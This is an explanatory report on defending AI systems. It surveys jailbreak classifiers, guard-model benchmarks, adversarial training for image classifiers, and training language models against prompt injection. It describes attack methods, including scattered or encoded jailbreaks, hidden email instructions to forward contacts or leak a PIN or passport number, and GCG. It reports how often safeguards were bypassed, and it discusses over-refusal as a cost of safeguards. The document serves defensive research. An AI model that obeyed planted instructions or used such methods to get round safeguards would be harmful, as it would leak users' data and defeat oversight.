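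Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could still get past the classifiers by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to answer in a code that looked innocent when read without the question. They built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

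| System | Running cost compared with the older classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers, not the language model. According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

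The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older classifiers and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system had been as easy to break as the older classifiers, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some tests. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

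### Off-the-shelf guards and stacks of safeguards

Most developers don't have Anthropic's resources and will start with a ready-made guard model, but these vary widely in performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten. LlamaGuard-7B blocked only 0.4% of harmless prompts but missed 88.1% of harmful ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B missed 12.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 25.7% of harmless ones. Attacks phrased as corporate security tests got past the guards 96.8% of the time. Error rates were much lower, from 8.9% to 27.8%, on prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The guards' makers may have tuned them to such prompts, so a developer should test a guard on private examples.

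A guard can easily achieve a low false-alarm rate by blocking almost nothing. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation, but choosing the best guard also requires knowing the share of attacks each one catches.

Adding more safeguards can provide little extra protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. An attack that adjusted to each safeguard succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no protection and on 3% with a guard model. One other safeguard reduced the rate to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

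The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted by adding up their separate results. Most had an adjustable threshold, which Alotaibi and Ahmed had set to block just 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms with all its safeguards running together, using harmless prompts that resemble what its own customers ask.

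The two papers disagree somewhat about probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the pair caught more recorded jailbreaks than either alone. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well but blocked none of the attacks optimised against it. Their attacker could calculate the probe's score for every attempt, which users of a hosted model normally can't do. A company that publishes both its model and its probe should expect results closer to Alotaibi and Ahmed's.

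An outside safeguard can make attacks more likely to succeed. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), rewording each prompt before passing it to Mistral-7B raised the attack success rate. The testers sampled only one answer per prompt, so a small rise could be chance, but it is worth checking for this effect before turning on such a safeguard.

### Comparing the remedies

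| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety data | New examples and a training run | Slow, since the new model needs full retesting | Plain requests like those in the data | More refusals of similar harmless requests |
| Adversarial training | Highest, since the developer also has to generate attacks | Slow, for the same reason | Attacks similar to those in training | Lower ordinary accuracy or more refusals |
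| Input and output classifiers | About 1% to 24% more computation for Anthropic's | Often weeks | Hazards in the rules, including many disguised requests | False alarms |
| Limits on actions or access | Usually little computation | Often fastest | Any attack that needs the blocked action, even an unknown one | Lost features and extra confirmations |

Limits on actions, such as requiring approval for payments, are the natural first choice for agents because they work even if nobody recognises a malicious email. They don't help when the harmful output is a chatbot's text, so the developer has to rely on training, classifiers or restrictions on who may use the chatbot.

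Open-weight developers have fewer options. DeepSeek could protect its own service with a classifier that blocks the public jailbreak, but only changes to the model itself carry over to the copies people download.

Developers of hosted models can combine the remedies. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk biology prompts by using safeguards inside and around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% in that test and answered 99% of the safe prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year of work.

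A developer can also launch with a crude limit and refine it later. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users whose harmless questions were blocked usually got a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting until the classifier was ready would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier. This reduced the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

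## Adversarial training for image classifiers

Adversarial training involves two searches at once, one for the alteration that does a model the most harm and one for a model that withstands it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined them in a single objective, which most later methods modify:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

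Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. The condition under "max" means no colour value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier $f$ assigns a lower probability to the correct label.

The "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted alteration with the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over pictures from the distribution $D$. The "min" represents the developer, who chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the average as low as possible. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the attacker can't change anything and the formula describes ordinary training.

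### An example small enough to do by hand

A toy classifier with only two inputs multiplies them by the weights (2, −1), adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For a cat with inputs (0.5, 0.2), the total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is the margin by which the answer is right.

Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.3. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the most damaging change lowers the first input to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.5. The total becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". For any classifier of this kind,

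$$\text{margin under attack}=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)=0.8-0.3\times 3=-0.1.$$

The developer can respond by training the model on the attacked input, still labelled "cat". The table compares one training step on the attacked input with one on the original, using the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and a step size of 1.

| Training input | New weights | Ordinary margin | Margin under attack |
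|---|---|---|---|
| No training | (2, −1) | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Original, (0.5, 0.2) | (2.16, −0.94) | 0.89 | −0.04 |
| Attacked, (0.2, 0.5) | (2.10, −0.74) | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Both steps help, but only the step on the attacked input produces a classifier that is still correct under the attack. That step shrinks the second weight much more than the other does, because the attacker had raised the second input to 0.5. The classifier therefore relies less on the input that was misleading it.

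### The projected gradient descent loop

In a deep network the most damaging direction changes as the picture changes, so no simple formula gives the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that researchers also used for testing before AutoAttack. Training works like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and their labels.
2. Change every colour value by a random amount within the budget.
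3. Calculate whether raising each colour value slightly would raise or lower the loss, then move the value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises it.
4. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, bring it back to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.
7. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

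For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps, each changing a pixel value by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 for the total change. Seven steps could move a value by 14, so step 4 of the procedure is needed to keep the attack within its budget. Step 7 ensures that the attacks on every batch are calculated against the current model.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single large step would take much less, but at this budget it didn't work for Mądry and colleagues. Their networks learned to handle the narrow set of alterations that one step produces and had no robustness to PGD.

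Projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss the alteration that raises the loss most. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much this mattered by starting the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. The paper conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

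Network size also mattered. A small network trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make it accurate. After adversarial training, a network ten times as wide reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy after ordinary training was 95.2%.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

The original objective gives the developer no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a classifier can fail on an attacked picture in two ways. It may get the picture wrong even without an attack, or it may get it right but be so close to changing its answer that a permitted alteration is enough. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of failure its own term:

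$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises the model for changing its answer when the attacker alters the picture, whether or not the answer was right. It needs no label, so a developer can also use unlabelled pictures for it. The number $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues tried different values on a fairly small network and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack:

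| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 increases robust accuracy by 5.0 points and reduces clean accuracy by 3.2. Raising it further to 5 adds only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1. A developer can choose $\beta$ using a table like this and the break-even calculation for attacked pictures, instead of taking the value with the highest robust accuracy.

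### Robust overfitting

Most of the wide lead that TRADES at first seemed to have over plain PGD training came from when researchers stopped training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. This accuracy reached 56.8% just after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

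They called this *robust overfitting*. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually does no harm, so many developers simply keep the final model. In adversarial training that can be an expensive habit:

| Pictures and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
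| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES overfitted too, and its published model came from an early point in training, but the plain PGD model it beat did not. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point, the model scored 57.7% against the attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. The methods are also close under AutoAttack, where TRADES leads by about half a point, so the lasting advantage of TRADES is that $\beta$ can be adjusted.

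If a developer uses the test set to choose the best point in training, the test set is no longer an independent check on the model. Rice and colleagues showed that a separate validation set avoids this problem. They held back 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, attacked them throughout training and kept the version of the model that did best on them. On a smaller network, this version had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version chosen using the test set itself.

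A thousand validation images are enough to detect an 8-point fall in robust accuracy, but too few to separate two good versions of a model, because the standard error is about 1.6 points when robust accuracy is around 53%. The developer has to attack these images, since clean accuracy can fall much less than robust accuracy. In one of the experiments that Wang and colleagues ran without synthetic images, clean accuracy fell by only 2.2 points after the best version, while robust accuracy fell by 9.7.

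Rice and colleagues also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, hiding part of each picture and blending pictures. None was clearly better than stopping early, except adding 500,000 pictures that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Combined with early stopping, this raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

### Weight perturbation and synthetic pictures

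The next improvements mostly worked by reducing robust overfitting. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) started from a pattern in trained models. When a small change to the parameters greatly increased the loss, the model tended to be much less robust on new pictures than on its training pictures. The proposed remedy attacks the parameters as well as the pictures. For each batch, the developer:

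1. makes attacked pictures with PGD
2. shifts the parameters in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, by at most about 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights
3. calculates the training update for the shifted model
4. applies the update and removes the shift

Adversarial weight perturbation favours models that keep working when their parameters change slightly. It adds only about 8% to training time, and it raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17%.

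A team that already stops training early should expect a smaller benefit from weight perturbation. On a smaller network, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy against PGD at the end of training by 10.3 points, from 44.4% to 54.7%. The models trained with and without it differed by only 2.6 points at their best checkpoints, which is the relevant comparison for a team that stops early. This fits the conclusion of *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that the gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting.

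Synthetic pictures made a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. For CIFAR-10 the generator needed no outside photographs, but it could produce millions of new examples. These are AutoAttack results for networks of the same size, trained for the same time:

| Synthetic pictures | Robust accuracy at the best point | At the end |
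|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting almost disappears at 500,000 images, and early stopping then makes little difference. The final checkpoint can score slightly higher than the "best" one because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using PGD on validation images. Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 50 million adds only about one percentage point, probably because the network is too small to use them all. Their model that scored 70.69% used 50 million images, a larger network and longer training.

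The quality of the synthetic images also matters. With a million images made in five generation steps instead of 20, robust accuracy was 57.8% rather than 63.4%. Common ways of varying existing images, such as cutting out patches or changing colours, gave no further benefit when synthetic images were used.

### The scores in order

The scores below come from AutoAttack, the test behind RobustBench, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Using the same strong test for every method matters because a weaker one can reverse their ranking. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports results for TRADES and for MART, a rival method that gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies. MART beat TRADES by 58.6% to 56.3% against 20-step PGD but trailed it by 51.1% to 53.1% under AutoAttack, so a team that tested only with PGD would have picked the weaker method.

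| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.65% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | PGD training, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic pictures (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic pictures (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
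| 2024 | Network and data sized by scaling laws (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The networks in the table differ in size, so the table doesn't compare training methods alone. Wang and colleagues list earlier results that help separate the effect of size from that of data. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% robust accuracy with a very large network and no added data. Their 2021 model used the same architecture, with synthetic pictures as the main addition, and scored 9 points higher. Clean accuracy also rose, so better data improved both sides of the trade-off that $\beta$ controls.

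### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

By 2023 the best results needed tens of millions of pictures and very large networks, and it was unclear how far more of the same would go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. One of them is

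$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of different training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

The fit showed that the previous record model was too big for the amount of data it had seen. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more data scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a network with 267 million parameters. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%. They also found that a developer can halve the size of the best network by using only about 10% more training computation, which is well worth doing if the classifier will run millions of times.

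The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, and up to a billion times what the paper's record model used. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes one family of networks and one training recipe. But the estimate is still a strong reason not to expect larger training runs alone to close the gap with humans.

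### When the attacked picture no longer shows its label

A ceiling of 90% would be odd if every attacked picture still clearly showed its original subject. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, which were 2,629 out of 10,000. Three people and GPT-4, a 2023 language model that can read images, tried to name the subject of each.

People were right about 64% of the time on the pictures the model got wrong. If they were also right on the 7,371 pictures the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers classed 727 pictures as invalid because too few people could identify the labelled subject. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning that the model and most people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a horse so much that people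 no longer saw a horse, so a classifier that reported what the picture now shows would be marked wrong.

An example in the TRADES paper has the same problem. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget. A perfect classifier gets every unaltered point right and every attacked point wrong, because the attacker can always push a point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets half of them right with or without an attack. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the budget is too large for the task, since a point pushed into the next stripe really does have the other label.

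The human study had only three participants, all members of the research team, and they saw only pictures that the model had got wrong. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, the model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, but removing only failures is bound to raise a score. A fairer check would include pictures that the model got right. The set of invalid pictures will also differ between models, because AutoAttack alters each picture to fool the model under test.

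Even so, the finding greatly reduces the value of the last few points on this benchmark. The gain from 73.71% to 75.28% is 157 pictures, while Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid ones in their own test. Part of a small gain could come from pictures where the model gives the official answer but most people would disagree with it. Before spending months on such a gain, a team should look at the attacked pictures that the old and new models classify differently. If people can't recognise many of them, the higher score is not much of an improvement.

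### Results from 2025 and 2026

MeanSparse still has the highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's 2026 comparison and uses the same network architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. It modifies the network after adversarial training, replacing small variations in the network's internal signals with their average so that an attacker has less to exploit. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries stop at 2024, so there is no directly comparable record for 2025 or 2026.

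Recent work has concentrated on using training data more effectively. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate training images and also trains the classifier to make its internal representations of images resemble the diffusion model's, which are already partly robust. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets.

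Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reported that some training pictures do harm. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a model got them wrong during training, then removed 10,000 from one end of the ranking or the other:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
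| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Their explanation is that an adversarially trained model can classify the hardest pictures only by memorising them. The model learned to classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest pictures correctly under attack when they were in the training data, but none of them when they weren't. It did well on easy pictures even if it had never seen them. The timing also fits robust overfitting, since robust accuracy on the hard training pictures began to climb just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall.

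Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest, so the hard pictures aren't useless or simply mislabelled. But adversarial training on the hardest pictures gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. These pictures seem to contain clues that are good enough for ordinary use but that an attacker can easily change.

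Removing hard pictures isn't clearly worth the loss of clean accuracy, though. It raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4 added 2.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3, without discarding any data. The best number of pictures to remove also changes with the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the hard pictures and soften their labels, for example by training the model to give the labeled answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%. Their method softens labels more for harder pictures. In their preliminary tests, softening the labels of hard pictures by a fixed amount improved robustness about as much as removing those pictures, with a marginal loss of clean accuracy.

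Softer labels may help less if a team already has millions of synthetic images, because the extra data has removed most of the robust overfitting. They are easy to try for a team with a small dataset and no good generator.

### What to change after a disappointing score

A robust accuracy of 45% could come from training for too long, having too little data, using too small a network or setting an unreasonable perturbation budget. To tell these causes apart, the team also needs to record robust accuracy on the training images and on a separate validation set throughout training.

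| What the team finds | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on validation pictures peaks early and then falls | Robust overfitting | Use the best earlier version, then add data before the next run |
| Robust accuracy is much higher on training pictures than on validation pictures, even at the best point | Too little data | Add real or synthetic pictures, or try weight perturbation |
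| Robust accuracy is low even on training pictures | Network too small, or training too short | Use a larger network or train for longer |
| More synthetic pictures no longer help | Network too small, or pictures too crude | Enlarge the network or improve the generator |
| People can't recognise many of the attacked pictures | Budget too large | Reduce the budget |

The stopping point is the first thing to check because doing so takes almost no work if the team has saved earlier versions of the model. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes one run in which a network ended training with 84% robust accuracy on its training pictures and 43% on the test set. A bigger network would have been the wrong first response because this one already fitted its training pictures well. Size can still help later. Rice and colleagues found that larger networks also overfitted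 but had better robust accuracy at their best point in training.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic images, the dataset and the network should grow at roughly the same rate. The computation needed for training depends on the two sizes multiplied together, so a team with ten times as much computation would make each about three times as large.

The team should set the budget according to what an attacker could plausibly do and what people can still recognise. It should not choose the budget to improve the score, since a smaller budget will nearly always do that. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its attack must have been too weak.

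Training with too small a budget is also risky. Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits resisted attacks within its training budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that budget. A team could show people pictures attacked at several budgets, find the largest budget at which people still reliably name the subject, and train for that. It should then retest the old model at the new budget to tell whether the new model is more robust or just faced an easier test.

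## Adversarial training for language models and agents

Developers of image classifiers can compute a new attack for every batch of training images, but attacks on language models take far longer to find because text is discrete. Running the jailbreak method GCG from scratch on 100,000 training examples would take about 26 billion queries. The attacks would also start to become outdated as soon as the model began learning from them.

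Deciding what the model should do in response is also harder. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the developer can reuse the old label. But suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise a message that contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer's contacts. The assistant should write the summary and ignore the instruction. Refusing would be safe but useless, and a model that learned to refuse whenever it saw an instruction in an email would also fail a user who wants it to answer a colleague's list of questions.

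### Defining the right response

OpenAI's models follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the model provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's messages, and last the output of tools such as a search engine or an inbox. They start with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses and narrow it one role at a time. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that would satisfy the $i$-th role, then

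$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets,}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The model should answer in French, since that request is compatible with the system message, and ignore the web page's instruction, which conflicts with it.

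This rule handles conflicts well but leaves a gap for agents. Forwarding the customer's contacts doesn't strictly conflict with summarising an email, since the assistant could do both. The developer therefore needs a further rule that the agent should not follow instructions in text from a tool unless the user has asked it to act on that text.

### Fine-tuning on collected attacks

The simplest kind of adversarial training for language models uses a fixed collection of attacks. The developer pairs each attack with the right response and fine-tunes the model on those pairs.

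StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2024, separates the trusted instruction from the untrusted data with special markers. A filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake them. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks, some of which have an unrelated instruction planted in their data. The target answer always responds only to the trusted instruction.

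SecAlign, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also uses the wrong answer. For each attacked input $x$ there is a preferred answer $y^+$, which does what the user asked, and a rejected answer $y^-$, which obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

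Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the bracketed term grows. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the bracketed term rises from 0 to $\log 4$, about 1.4. StruQ directly trains the model only to give the right answer, so it does less to lower the probability of the wrong one.

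*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to produce both the right and wrong answers automatically for text-processing tasks. Each training example contains two instructions, and a Python program carries out each of them, so both answers are exact and the developer doesn't need a language model to write or judge either.

Fine-tuning on a fixed collection of attacks takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But the attacks stay the same while the model improves, and the model may learn to recognise their style without learning to ignore other instructions that appear in data. Adaptive attacks later got past both StruQ and a successor to SecAlign.

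### Training on internal representations

Another group of methods avoids searching for attack text by working on the language model's activations, also called representations. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Like pixel values, they can be changed by small amounts.

Circuit breakers, published in 2024, aim to disrupt the internal activity that accompanies harmful answers, whatever prompt led to it. The developer needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones, but no jailbreaks. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text and $h_\theta(x)$ the new model's. The two training losses are

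$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\big),\qquad L_{\text{ordinary}}=\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore pushes the new model's representation of harmful text away from the old model's, while the second keeps its representation of ordinary text where it was. When a jailbreak gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the model tends to break off or produce nonsense. That is acceptable when the request is for weapons instructions, but an agent attacked halfway through a legitimate task should ignore the attack and carry on.

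Latent adversarial training is closer to the image recipe. It splits the network into an early part $h_\theta$ and a later part $g_\theta$, and lets the attacker alter the activations that pass between them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the version for jailbreaks, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to find the change $\delta$ that makes the model most likely to give a harmful answer. The developer trains the model to refuse despite this change. Each attack takes a few gradient steps instead of thousands of queries.

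The disadvantage is that $\delta$ may not correspond to any text a person could write. Training can be wasted on resisting internal changes that no prompt would cause, and the budget $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure how much rewording the model can withstand. Developers therefore have to test both methods with real prompts. Adaptive attacks later got past circuit breakers as well.

### Keeping the attack in the loop

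Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 alongside HarmBench in 2024 to reduce the computation needed to use GCG during training. They kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts. In each round, they took eight prompts from the pool and improved them with five GCG steps against the current model. They then trained the model to avoid the harmful answers and refuse, and returned the improved prompts to the pool so that the attacks kept getting better over many rounds. Five steps take 2,560 queries per prompt, compared with 256,000 for a full GCG run. Ordinary conversations in the training mix help the model stay useful, and replacing a fifth of the pool at regular intervals stops it from filling with near-copies.

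R2D2 made a model much harder to break with GCG, but it helped less against attacks that reword a request in ordinary language. GCG was the only attack used in its training loop. Training against attacks that adapt to the model is of limited use if those attacks are all of one type.

Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge has a language model write the attacks, which makes them more varied. The attacker, a model without safety training, proposes a message, sees whether the current defender broke its rules, then revises the message and tries again until it runs out of attempts. To train the defender with reinforcement learning, a program scores several of its answers to the final message, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The attacker's parameters stay fixed, but its attacks get harder as the defender improves because it revises them against the current defender.

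The scoring program has to be right even when an attacker is trying to confuse the defender. Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple rules that a few lines of Python can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always producing valid JSON (a standard data format). They left out jailbreaks because a language-model judge would have to score them, and the defender might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The tasks also had to stay easy, because otherwise an attacker could win by asking for something difficult, such as counting thousands of words, and the defender's failure would have nothing to do with the hierarchy.

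One group of tasks penalises over-refusal. In these, a harmless request looks forbidden, for instance because it concerns a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and the defender fails if it refuses. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the whole collection:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
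| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour when the system message contains a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless requests that resemble password attacks | 91% | 90% |
| Difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Conversations in which graders prefer it to an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The fall in unsafe behaviour is the most encouraging result, since the training contained no jailbreaks. The model seems to have learned to follow the system message more reliably, including when that message is a safety policy. But it got worse at ordinary conversation. Guo and colleagues call the 5-point fall slight, though it could matter to a company that sells a chatbot. A separate score for how well users would like the model's style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. Science questions would not have revealed the problem, so the checks after training should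 include the kind of conversation that customers have.

### How Google hardened Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of adversarial training on a commercial model. In the paper's tests, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

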